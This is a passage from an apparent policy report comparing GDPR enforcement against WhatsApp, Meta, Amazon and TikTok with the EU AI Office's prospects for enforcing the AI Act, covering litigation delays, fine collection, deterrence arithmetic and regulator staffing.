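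The Board rejected the DPC's method. It found that every infringement had to count towards the fine, and that the provision on linked infringements set only the maximum. It also found that the relevant turnover was that of the whole group headed by Facebook (now Meta), and that the DPC could use it to set the fine as well as to calculate the maximum. The Board ordered a higher fine but left the amount to the DPC.

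The DPC adopted its final decision on 20 August 2021 and announced it on 2 September, attributing the increase in the fine to a "clear instruction" from the Board (Data Protection Commission, 2021). It also reprimanded WhatsApp and ordered it to correct its notices. The new fine of €225 million was four and a half times the top of the Irish range, but it came to about 50 cents per affected person. According to Conformally, €90 million of it was for breaching the general principle of transparency, an infringement that the DPC's draft had not included. The other €135 million was still well above the original proposal, so the Board's method of calculation probably contributed to the increase as well.

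### Four years on whether WhatsApp could sue

WhatsApp brought an appeal and a judicial review against the DPC in Ireland. LK Shields' *WhatsApp Decision and the Data Protection Commission* (2021) dates reports of the judicial review to 16 September. WhatsApp also asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision, arguing among other things that the Board had "exceeded its competence", according to IAPP's *Details emerge on appeal of WhatsApp's 225M euro GDPR fine*. The Irish High Court paused its cases to await the outcome of the EU case.

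On 7 December 2022 the General Court dismissed WhatsApp's EU action without considering whether the Board was right. It regarded the Board's decision as an intermediate step that was addressed to regulators and did not directly concern WhatsApp. The company could challenge only the DPC's final decision, before an Irish court. WhatsApp appealed in February 2023, and an Advocate General at the Court of Justice delivered an opinion in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

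The Court of Justice reversed the dismissal on 10 February 2026, in case C-97/23 P. The Court's press release, *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), gives two main reasons. The Board's decision was an EU body's final position on the points in dispute, and it bound the national authorities. It also directly concerned WhatsApp, because the DPC had to record the infringements the Board had found and had no discretion to change them.

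The second reason is persuasive. The Board made the DPC add several of these infringements to its draft decision, which plainly changed WhatsApp's legal position. Under the General Court's approach, WhatsApp would have had to complain to an Irish judge, who cannot annul an act of an EU body and would have had to refer the question back to the EU courts in Luxembourg.

WhatsApp's victory was purely procedural. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court to decide the merits, including whether WhatsApp infringed the GDPR. Either side can then appeal that decision on points of law.

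### The cases waiting behind it

The dispute has also delayed other fines. In November 2022 the DPC fined Meta €265 million over data that outsiders had scraped from its platforms (The Irish Times, *Meta challenge over €265m fines must go ahead, Court of Appeal rules*, 2025). Meta challenged the decision the following month, and in July 2023 it asked the High Court to adjourn the proceedings until the EU courts had decided the WhatsApp case. The DPC broadly agreed that at least part of Meta's challenge should wait, and the judge adjourned all of it.

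The DPC then appealed against the full adjournment and won. In March 2025, the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited -v- The Data Protection Commission & Ors* (Collins, 2025) required the case to proceed. According to *Meta Platforms Ireland v Data Protection Commission*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the court reasoned that if WhatsApp lost in Luxembourg, Meta's case might have to wait about 24 months for WhatsApp's Irish proceedings to finish. If WhatsApp won, the delay could be a further 40 months, because the General Court would have to decide the merits and another appeal might follow. The judges preferred that the High Court itself refer any doubtful question of EU law to the Court of Justice.

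In February 2026, WhatsApp won court backing to challenge the fine. If the forty months run from that judgment, the EU litigation could last until the middle of 2029, more than ten years after the DPC opened its inquiry. *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (Foo, 2026) reports that a ruling on how the DPC calculated the penalty would allow several other appeals to progress. Meta alone had nine appeals pending against the DPC in October 2025, according to High Court judge Cahill in *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v Data Protection Commissioner* (2025).

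WhatsApp has also not paid its fine, because an Irish data protection fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it. By September 2026 the DPC had received barely €20 million from all its fines, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), so it cannot have collected WhatsApp's €225 million.

### Where the time went

The table divides the 86 months between the opening of the inquiry and the Court of Justice's judgment into stages. The court stage starts with the final Irish decision, a few weeks before WhatsApp filed its challenges.

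| Stage | Dates | Months | Would a single enforcer face it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 10 Dec 2018 to 9 Sept 2019 | 9.0 | Yes |
| Drafting the decision and hearing WhatsApp | 9 Sept 2019 to 24 Dec 2020 | 15.5 | Yes |
| Objections and attempted compromise | 24 Dec 2020 to 3 June 2021 | 5.3 | Mostly not |
| Dispute before the Board | 3 June to 28 July 2021 | 1.8 | No |
| Revision of the Irish decision | 28 July to 20 Aug 2021 | 0.8 | No |
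| EU courts: can WhatsApp sue the Board? | 20 Aug 2021 to 10 Feb 2026 | 53.7 | No |
| EU courts: did WhatsApp break the law? | From 10 Feb 2026 | Undecided | Yes |

The DPC's own work took 24 and a half months, cooperation between the authorities took eight, and the courts took nearly 54. Despite its reputation for slowness, the cooperation stage accounted for less than a tenth of the total time and only a quarter of the time up to the final decision.

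The DPC reached this decision fairly quickly by Irish standards, 32 months after opening the inquiry. A separate case about WhatsApp's terms of service took almost 56 months, starting with a complaint on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. The authorities disagreed about whether WhatsApp could rely on its contract with users to process their data for service improvement and security (Data Protection Commission, 2023), and the Board settled the matter in December 2022. The Data Protection Commission's final decision, *Inquiry into WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2023), dated 12 January 2023, imposed a fine of €5.5 million.

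The Tullamore hospital case took even longer, though it involved no foreign authority. Three cases are too few to establish an average, but they suggest that Ireland's two years of work on WhatsApp were not exceptional. EU legislators have since agreed on deadlines for this stage of cross-border cases.

### What a single enforcer can save

A single enforcer would have avoided most of the eight months of cooperation. It would still have needed the part WhatsApp used to respond to new material, because any regulator that makes its case tougher has to hear the company again.

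The larger time saving is in court. WhatsApp and the Board spent more than four years arguing about who could sue whom, which was possible only because one body had dictated the result and another had issued the decision. An AI Act fine comes from the Commission alone, so a provider can argue the substance from the start. By this count, divided enforcement accounted for nearly 62 of the 86 months, or 72%.

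That share exaggerates what the AI Office will gain. The Irish High Court could have considered the merits while the EU case continued, so its decision to wait contributed to the delay. The Court of Justice has now settled admissibility, so later GDPR cases will not need another four years for it, although companies can still fight one fine in both Irish and EU courts. Most importantly, if WhatsApp had been able to argue the merits in 2021, those proceedings might well have taken up the same years.

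The Commission's competition case over Google's Android software shows how long court challenges can take. The Commission was the only enforcer, and nobody doubted Google's right to sue. It imposed its fine in 2018, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal only in July 2026, confirming a penalty of €4.1 billion, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*. Having a single enforcer thus brings a case to its merits sooner, but a company with enough at stake can still litigate them for eight years.

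Eight months of cooperation between authorities made WhatsApp's fine at least four and a half times as large. The AI Office would save that time, but no other authority could toughen a weak decision by the Office in that way.

### What the AI Office should expect

The first 24 and a half months are the best guide this case offers to an AI Office investigation, because they involved one regulator and one company. A case about an AI model might take longer, because the DPC could read WhatsApp's privacy policy online, whereas an official who suspects that a developer skipped safety tests needs internal records and perhaps an evaluation of the model. The AI Office could also be faster, since it supervises few companies, most of the large ones have signed a detailed code, and it need not copy the Irish practice of giving an investigator's finished file to a separate decision-maker.

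The first cases under a new law are also slow because basic questions about the law are unsettled. Three years after the GDPR began to apply, Europe's regulators still disagreed about whose turnover to count and how to treat multiple infringements when calculating a fine. The AI Act will raise similarly basic questions, such as what counts as state-of-the-art testing, and the first provider to receive a large fine will have good reason to contest the regulator's answers. Other providers may then ask to have their own cases paused until that one is decided, as Meta did.

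If the AI Office opened a case at the end of 2026 and took two years to decide it, and the provider then litigated for as long as Google did, the fine would become final in about 2036. For a model already on the market, corrective measures would matter more than the fine, and they could take effect much earlier because a court challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission decision under EU law.

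## Fines on Meta, Amazon and TikTok, and the fines the AI Act allows

The three largest fines that data protection authorities imposed under the GDPR before 2026 were €1.2 billion on Meta, €746 million on Amazon and €530 million on TikTok. None of the three companies has paid. A Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's fine in March 2026, and Meta and TikTok are still contesting theirs. The fines are unpaid for different reasons, and only some of those reasons apply to the AI Office.

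### Meta: €1.2 billion that Ireland had not proposed

Meta keeps much of its European Facebook users' data in the United States. In July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down the agreement under which many companies sent personal data there, because US law gave intelligence agencies too much access to it. The case arose from a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. Meta continued to transfer data under standard contractual clauses, contract terms that the European Commission has approved for this purpose. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US*, these transfers infringed Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires appropriate safeguards.

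Meta would have paid no fine if the other authorities had accepted the DPC's draft decision (The Irish Times, 2023). They objected, and on 13 April 2023 the European Data Protection Board ruled that Ireland must impose one. The Board's chair called Meta's transfers "systematic, repetitive and continuous" in the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023). The DPC adopted its final decision a month later and attributes the fine to the Board's ruling.

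The decision also ordered Meta to suspend transfers to the United States by 12 October 2023 and to stop unlawful processing there, including storage, by 12 November, according to Matheson's *EU-US Data Transfers Back in the Spotlight Following Record €1.2bn Fine*. Orders like these can cost a company whose systems span both continents more than a fine, so a draft without a fine was not necessarily lenient. But in July 2023 the Commission approved a new data agreement with the United States, which gave Meta a lawful way to continue and left the fine, which Ireland had not wanted, as the main penalty.

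Meta has challenged the DPC's decision in Ireland and the Board's decision in the EU's General Court (case T-325/23, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft). *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling* (Newman, 2026) explains that the WhatsApp judgment of February 2026 allows the EU action to go ahead. The judgment left the question of whether Meta deserved the fine to later proceedings.

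### Amazon: the infringements stand, the fine does not

Luxembourg's National Commission for Data Protection (CNPD) is Amazon's lead authority. It opened its investigation in April 2019, after a French digital rights group complained about advertising based on customers' behaviour. Amazon relied on its "legitimate interests" to process the data instead of asking for consent. In July 2021 the CNPD found that this was unlawful and that Amazon had failed to inform customers and to respect their rights to see, correct and delete their data. It imposed the fine and ordered Amazon to comply or pay €746,000 a day.

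A first court upheld the whole decision in March 2025. On 12 March 2026 the higher Administrative Court confirmed most of the infringements but annulled the decision. PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, gives the court's two main reasons:

- The CNPD had not established that Amazon acted intentionally or negligently. In December 2023 the Court of Justice had ruled that an authority must do so before it can impose any GDPR fine. The CNPD had treated fault only as a factor in setting the amount.
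- The CNPD had not considered whether a milder measure would be enough. It had treated a fine as the normal result of an infringement.

The first reason rests on a Court of Justice ruling that the regulator could not have taken into account, because it came more than two years after the CNPD's decision. The ruling still applied, since that court's interpretation of an EU law holds from the day the law took effect. The Luxembourg judges could not decide for themselves whether Amazon had been negligent, because Amazon was entitled to have the regulator assess that first.

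CNPD (2026) presents the case as a success because Amazon had complied with its order before the hearing. Amazon now asks for consent, a real change for a very large number of customers, but it is hard to say what caused the change. A judge had suspended the order in December 2021, and Amazon may have been reacting to the threat of the order, the fine or other rulings on advertising. According to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026), the CNPD's president said in August 2026 that it was preparing a new decision with the other 26 EU authorities, but she could not say when it would come or what it would contain.

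The AI Office is less likely to make this mistake, because Article 101 of the AI Act states the fault requirement explicitly, so the Commission can collect evidence of fault from the start of an investigation. Its informal dialogues should help, since a provider that ignored a warning from the AI Office would struggle to claim that it did not know of the problem. A provider that followed the Code of Practice will have a better defence. The Court of Justice can also correct the amount of an AI Act fine itself, so an error in calculating the fine need not send the whole case back to the Commission.

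### TikTok: an order that worried the company more than the fine

TikTok stored European users' data outside China, but employees in China could access it remotely, which counts as a transfer under the GDPR. The DPC began an inquiry in September 2021 and announced its decision on 2 May 2025. It fined TikTok €485 million for not showing that the data was adequately protected, and €45 million for not telling users about the transfers to China in its privacy policy. It also gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers.

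Under Irish law, an appeal automatically suspends a fine but not an order, as Irish Legal News' *High Court* explains. TikTok therefore had to ask a judge to suspend the order. PPC Land reports that TikTok argued obeying it would cost billions. The High Court suspended the order in November 2025. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the judges reasoned that the risk to users was limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok was nearly impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court left the suspension in place on 30 April 2026.

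By mid-June the High Court had decided the main appeal. It rejected most of TikTok's eleven grounds and upheld both findings of infringement, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026). But it found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law, and had not explained why TikTok's newer privacy measures did not justify a different remedy. The court set aside the corrective orders and told the DPC to reconsider them. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* adds that the transfers can continue in the meantime, and that TikTok can still contest the size of its fine.

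Digital Policy Alert dates TikTok's appeal to 27 May 2025, so the High Court took little more than a year to rule on the infringements. Meta's fine is two years older and has not reached that stage. The most likely reason is that the authorities had agreed on the TikTok decision, so the EU courts had no Board ruling to review. The AI Office also decides without such a ruling, so in this respect TikTok's case is a better guide to the Office's future than Meta's.

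### Small shares of very large turnovers

The table compares each fine, converted into dollars at the exchange rate of the time, with the corporate group's worldwide turnover in the preceding year. The turnover figures for Meta and Amazon come from their annual results. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is privately held, so its figure comes from press reports.

| Company | Fine | Turnover in the preceding year | Share of turnover | Highest fine allowed (4%) |
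|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €1.2 billion ($1.3 billion) | $117 billion (2022) | 1.1% | $4.7 billion |
| Amazon | €746 million ($0.9 billion) | $386 billion (2020) | 0.2% | $15.4 billion |
| TikTok | €530 million ($0.6 billion) | about $155 billion (2024) | 0.4% | $6.2 billion |

Meta's fine equalled about four days of revenue, and Amazon's less than one. The legal maximum limited none of the three fines. Meta's was a little over a quarter of the maximum, TikTok's about a tenth and Amazon's about 6%. All three would also have been legal under the AI Act's lower cap of 3%.

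### What Ireland has collected

The Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *Fines* lists every fine it has imposed. In April 2026 the fines totalled €4.04 billion, of which the DPC had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Meta had paid €17 million of that in a single payment, over a decision of March 2022, and Twitter had paid €450,000. The other 19 fines collected, worth about €2.6 million in total, came mostly from banks, councils, universities and health bodies. Eleven fines on Meta, WhatsApp, TikTok and LinkedIn, worth just over €4 billion, were under appeal.

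The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) compares the fines imposed and paid each year, for example €652 million and €582,500 for 2024. This comparison makes the DPC look better at collecting fines than it is. The €582,500 appears to be money received in 2024 for earlier fines, because it exactly matches the total of three fines from late 2022 and 2023, on two care companies and the Department of Health. The only fine from 2024 that the DPC's list marks as collected is €40,000 from Maynooth University.

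The total had grown to about €4.5 billion by September 2026, while the amount paid had barely changed, according to The Irish Times. Most of the increase came from fines of €403 million on Google for its handling of location data. Google had gone to court by early November (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). LinkedIn's case suggests that the challenge may take years. The DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024, and two years later the parties were still arguing about preliminary issues (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026).

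Ireland's collection rate is only 0.5% because appeals are holding up nearly all of the unpaid money. The companies will have to pay if the DPC wins, but until then they can use the money at no risk.

The AI Act should largely remove this advantage. A company that challenges a Commission fine normally has to pay it provisionally or provide a financial guarantee. A guarantee costs money, and interest accrues on the unpaid fine. The AI Office may well lose cases in the EU courts, but it is unlikely to wait years for billions in fines with no security for the debt.

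### How often a case ends in a fine

Schrems's organisation noyb, which brings privacy complaints across Europe, found that on average 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023 (*Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*, 2025). Slovakia had the highest share, at 6.84%, and the Netherlands the lowest, at 0.03%. Ireland's share was 0.26%.

These percentages are poor estimates of a large company's risk of being fined. noyb's denominator includes every complaint about an unanswered letter or an unwanted cookie, and most of those would never justify a fine. The clearest example is the Dutch authority, which is at the bottom of noyb's list. In August 2026 it fined Uber €825 million, more than Luxembourg had fined Amazon, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without telling them first, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *825 Milliounen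 Euro* (2026).

noyb also surveyed data protection professionals. About 67% of them thought that a fine on their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% thought so even of a fine on another company. The survey measured opinion and noyb campaigns for more fines, so it is modest evidence. Still, the second figure matters for AI. There are so few frontier developers that each will study a fine on any of the others.

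### The two caps, and a mistake about Article 101

The GDPR caps fines at €20 million or 4% of turnover, and the AI Act caps fines on model providers at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher in each case. Under both laws, the percentage sets the cap for companies with turnover above €500 million, and the fixed amount sets it for smaller ones.

The lower cap that Christoph gives for withholding information, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, appears to come from a different article of the AI Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, lists those figures under Article 99(5), which sets fines for giving incorrect or misleading information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify products. The European Commission's text of Article 101, which governs fines on model providers, has no such lower cap.

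Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Under the actual text, Alphabet would face the same maximum fine for refusing to hand over its safety records as for breaking the rules those records might reveal. On the mistaken reading, the maximum for refusing would be only a third as large, so a company with violations to hide would do better to withhold its records.

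### What it takes to deter a company

A company that thinks only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. The fine deters it when

p × F ÷ (1 + r)^t > G

Here p is the probability that the company eventually pays a fine, F is the size of the fine, and t is the number of years until payment. The rate r is the annual return the company can earn on money it has not yet paid, and G is what it gains from the breach.

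Suppose a developer with a turnover of €50 billion saves €100 million by skipping a required evaluation. It estimates a 25% chance of a €500 million fine, or 1% of its turnover, and earns 10% a year on its money. These numbers are illustrative.

- If it had to pay at once, the expected cost would be 0.25 × €500 million = €125 million. The fine would deter it.
- If it paid after an investigation of two years, the cost in today's money would be €125 million ÷ 1.21, or about €103 million. The fine would only just deter it.
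- If it paid after two years of investigation and eight in court, the cost would be €125 million ÷ 2.59, or about €48 million. Breaking the rule would be profitable.

With the ten-year delay, the Commission would need a fine of about €1.04 billion to deter this company. That is below the cap of €1.5 billion, but it is more than 2% of turnover, roughly twice the share that Meta's record fine represented. The rules on provisional payment therefore matter a great deal, because they can move a developer from the third case to the second without changing the size of the fine.

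Doubling either the probability or the size of a fine doubles its expected cost. At the 1.3% probability that noyb found, even an immediate fine at the cap would have an expected cost of only €19.5 million in this example, so no fine the AI Act allows could deter the company. The AI Office should achieve a much higher probability with a few dozen providers to watch, but only if it can detect a skipped evaluation.

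The formula leaves out bad publicity, lawsuits by customers and the attention that an investigation takes from senior managers, so it probably makes companies look more willing to break the law than they are. It also assumes that G is known. For an AI developer, the gain from breaking the law is often time, such as a release three weeks earlier than a rival's, and nobody outside the company can reliably estimate what that time is worth.

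### A cap that lags behind a growing company

Article 101 bases the 3% on turnover "in the preceding financial year". That is a fair measure of the present size of an established company such as Alphabet, but it may not be for a young laboratory. Fortune reported in November 2026, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

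Multiplying each quarter by four gives a rough annual figure. Based on the 2025 quarter, annual revenue would be $5.6 billion and the cap $168 million. Based on the 2026 quarter, revenue would be $68 billion and the cap about $2.04 billion, and the company would take in $168 million in less than a day. Its actual turnover for 2025 will differ somewhat from the first estimate, but not by enough to close a twelvefold gap.

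The cap deters a fast-growing company less because it depends on the company's size last year, while the gain from a breach depends on its size now. If, for illustration, an early release added 1% to quarterly revenue of $17 billion, the company would take in an extra $170 million, slightly more than the cap calculated from the earlier quarter. The added profit would be smaller, but even a certain and immediate fine at the legal maximum might not outweigh it.

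Slow enforcement reduces the problem. Article 101 refers to the "preceding financial year" without saying what that year must precede. In competition cases the Commission counts back from the date of its decision. If it does the same here, a case that opens now and ends in late 2028 will use the turnover of 2027, so the cap will reflect much of the company's growth. The problem is greatest for quick fines, such as one on a laboratory that refuses to answer a request for information, where speed is most useful.

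Growth of this kind cannot last for many years, so the difficulty is probably temporary for Anthropic, but it will recur with each new company that grows as fast. A developer with turnover below €500 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, however much its investors have put in, and one that gives its models away may have little turnover. If such a developer belongs to a rich group, the Commission will want to count the group's turnover, as the Board did with WhatsApp. The company's lawyers would probably contest that, because Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover.

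### Does withdrawal matter more than any fine?

In serious cases the AI Office can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power may well matter more than the fines. TikTok said that obeying the order against it would cost billions, compared with a fine of €530 million that it did not yet have to pay.

Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU. Each month off the European market would cost it about 1.7% of its annual revenue, so in less than two months it would lose more than the highest possible fine. The loss would also grow as soon as the company's revenue did. Withdrawal can also stop a dangerous model from being used, which a fine cannot.

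One argument against such a power is that a regulator can rarely use it. A model may underlie thousands of European products, and withdrawing it would hurt hospitals and small firms that have done nothing wrong. Judges will also be cautious. In TikTok's case they suspended the order because its harm would have been hard to undo, and a developer could make the same argument to the EU courts. The Commission can refund a fine if it loses in court, but it cannot restore the customers a developer lost during a year off the market. If a model's weights are already public, a recall will not remove the copies people have downloaded.

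Withdrawing an American model would also have political consequences. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google about $1 billion in July 2026 under its digital competition rules. A ban on a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction. In the formula, withdrawal has a very large F and perhaps a very small p.

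The two powers also depend on each other, because the penalty for ignoring a withdrawal request is a fine under the 3% cap. When Article 101 lists the factors for setting an amount, it mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up while a company refuses to comply. But its opening sentence authorises only fines, so it is doubtful that the Commission could charge a provider by the day, as Norway did with Meta. A developer that earns more from Europe than the fine might decide to pay and carry on, although few large companies would want to be seen defying a safety decision.

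Whether fines or restrictions on a model matter more therefore depends on the breach. A provider that publishes a poor summary of its training data will not believe a threat to take its model off the market, so only a fine can put pressure on it. If a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, restricting it within days matters more than any fine the Commission could impose two years later.

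## Staff and budgets at data protection authorities and at the AI Office

The AI Office can fine a developer for skipping a safety test only if its staff find out. European data protection authorities have also had trouble detecting violations, and critics have long complained that they have too few staff, especially staff who understand technology.

### What the national authorities have

In 2021 ICCL counted 2,950 full-time staff at the EU's data protection authorities. Only 9.7% of them, about 286 people, were technology specialists, an average of fewer than 11 per member state. More than half of the national authorities had annual budgets of €5 million or less, while Germany accounted for almost a third of spending on authorities that oversee the private sector.

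Those figures are now five years old. EDPB (2022) published the authorities' budgets for 2020 to 2022, but cautioned that the authorities differ in their powers, activities and financial responsibilities. A ranking by budget is therefore only a rough guide to how well each can investigate a technology firm.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises the EU institutions, held 70 interviews with representatives of data protection authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023, according to *GDPR in Practice* (Riehle, 2024). FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* reports that most authorities struggled with large numbers of complaints, a growing workload and a lack of money and staff. Regulators have an incentive to say they need more money, but these reports also came from countries that supervise no large technology firms.

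### Golf scores and neighbours' cameras

Helen Dixon, who headed Ireland's DPC until 2024, blames part of the problem on the kind of complaint that authorities receive. She told a conference in May 2026 that many are really employment disputes, while others come from neighbours arguing about security cameras or golf club members who want camera footage to settle a dispute over scores. The GDPR sets no enforcement priorities, so an authority works through an "endless list of complaints" in order of arrival, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues* (2026).

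The Data Protection Commission says it takes a risk-based approach and puts resources where they benefit the most people. Both accounts can be right, because an authority can choose its large inquiries by risk and still have to answer everyone who writes in.

In 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 16,160 new cases and concluded 11,734. The number of new cases, which includes requests for advice as well as complaints, was about 46% higher than in 2024. About a quarter of the DPC's 295 staff deal directly with complaints, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). If those 74 or so people handled all the new cases, each would have received almost one every working day. The DPC also received 6,521 notifications of data breaches, half of them about correspondence sent to the wrong person.

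AI is adding to the workload. People now use chatbots to write complaints. These complaints are longer and have more documents attached, and officials have to work out what the person is complaining about. By June 2026 the DPC was on course to receive more than 20,000 complaints that year.

Small complaints use up money and managers' attention, but three-quarters of the DPC's staff do other work, so these complaints can't be the whole reason that a large inquiry takes years.

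The AI Office bears little of this burden, because the public can use its complaint form only for AI systems, not for the models behind them. Many users could still complain about a popular chatbot, but Article 85 of the AI Act requires authorities only to take complaints into account in their supervision, whereas the GDPR requires them to handle each one. The AI Office can therefore set aside minor complaints.

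### Ireland's larger budget

The DPC had 213 staff in early 2024 and 251 at the start of 2025, as Kroet reported. It had 295 by the end of that year, so its staff grew by more than a third in two years. Its funding for 2025 was €29.12 million, about €1 million more than in 2024.

In 2025 the DPC's workforce grew by 18%, while the number of cases it concluded grew by 12%. It concluded 43% more cross-border complaints than the year before, but the backlog still grew. Some of the new employees were probably still learning the job, so part of the benefit of hiring them may come later.

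In July 2025 the DPC asked the Irish government to raise its budget by more than €10 million, to €39.8 million for 2026. It received about €3 million extra, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025). The DPC argued that it needed the money partly to counter an "(unfair) narrative" about its record, and said that member states and members of the European Parliament were scrutinising it intensely. It also compared itself with the European Commission's Digital Services Act team, which had 270 staff and €55 million for that law alone. The DPC then had about 280 staff and €29.4 million for all its duties.

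The same correspondence indicates that factors other than the size of the budget sometimes limited hiring. The DPC had underspent in earlier years, and in 2025 Ireland's public expenditure department told it to pause recruitment for four to six weeks.

A larger budget also doesn't change how an authority interprets the law. More investigators might have helped Ireland finish its draft decisions on WhatsApp and Meta a year earlier without making them any stricter.

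The authorities could also share staff. In July 2026 the EDPB described plans for authorities that receive complaints to make resources available to the lead authority "where useful" (EDPB, 2026). This makes sense for a large case that affects every country, but many of the authorities that would lend staff are short-staffed themselves.

### How many people work at the AI Office

The AI Office has about half as many employees as the DPC, and only about half of those work in the two units most concerned with enforcement.

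The AI Office has grown quickly. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, around 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* by Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but the office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

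The Office's 145 staff work in six units. The regulation and compliance unit had 34 people and the AI safety unit had 38, for a total of 72. Other units work on areas such as robotics and AI innovation, according to the European Commission's page about the Office. Some of their expertise may help in an investigation, but promoting robotics is a different job from checking whether a developer has tested its model properly.

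Published figures for the safety unit range from 36 to more than 40:

- In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the European Parliament that it had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*).
- At the end of July, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees, according to TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.
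- In late September *The New York Times* counted about 40, as summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

These counts almost certainly cover the same unit. A few people joining or leaving, or a different way of counting contract staff, would explain the gap. The campaign group SaferAI estimates that "only about 35 people work on enforcement", but this figure appears to cover just one of the two units.

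The sources differ more on new posts. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the AI Office by 38 people, but Tech Policy Press describes the posts as a Commission proposal that depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The second account is more precise, so the posts should not count as staff who were at work when enforcement began. The safety unit also had 38 people that month, which makes the two figures easy to confuse. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan for 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test AI products under supervision. The 38 posts may be part of those 53, so adding the two figures could count some posts twice.

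The Office's budget is harder to establish. Transformer reports €46.5 million, a figure from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. TNW reports that five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 that the Office's "resourcing trajectory" did not match its likely tasks. One of them, Voss, belongs to the same German party as the Commission's president.

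### Why hiring is slow

Recent job advertisements for the AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax. This is good pay for an academic, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars. The Commission has rigid pay scales, so it has little room to offer more to a candidate it particularly wants.

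Applicants wait months for a decision, and some take other jobs in the meantime. Commission staff must also be EU citizens, which excludes most people who have worked on frontier models in California. Recruiters also face informal pressure to balance nationalities. Many European specialists have already moved to the United States, London or Paris, and few seem eager to move to Brussels.

Senior posts have been especially slow to fill. In autumn 2025, the safety unit had no head. The post of lead scientific adviser, who helps the Office test and evaluate general-purpose models, was also empty, though applications had closed in December 2024. The European Commission says the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as adviser by the start of enforcement in August 2026.

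The Office has nevertheless recruited some well-qualified people, including a researcher from Oxford and the RAND research institute, and others from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. A sense of public duty, or a wish to influence the first law of its kind, evidently makes up for some of the lost salary. But at least two employees left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025.

The UK institute employed about 250 people in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. Its technical staff alone outnumbered the AI Office's entire safety unit a year later by more than two to one. It pays more than ordinary civil service jobs and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Its founders freed it from much of the government's usual procedure. It also began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, although a starting grant is a poor guide to annual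 spending.

The British comparison suggests that a government can hire AI specialists if it changes its own employment rules. It is a weaker guide to how many people enforcement needs, because the UK institute is a research body that can study whatever it finds most important and has no fines to defend in court. But developers can legally refuse the institute access to a model, while refusing the AI Office now puts them at risk of a fine.

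### Staff per firm

The next table compares the number of staff with the number of firms or services they supervise. The Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* says that organisations have registered 4,218 data protection officers with the DPC, and the table uses that figure as the number of organisations the DPC supervises. The true number is much higher, because many organisations don't need a data protection officer and a group of companies can share one. The numbers of AI providers are assumptions, because the Commission's list of signatories to the Code of Practice leaves out providers that did not sign.

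| Regulator | Staff | Firms or services | Staff per firm or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish DPC | 295 | More than 4,218 | Less than 0.07 |
| Commission's Digital Services Act team | 270 | About 25 | About 11 |
| AI Office, compliance and safety units | 72 | 30 (assumed) | 2.4 |
| AI Office, safety unit only | 38 | 8 with systemic-risk models (assumed) | 4.8 |

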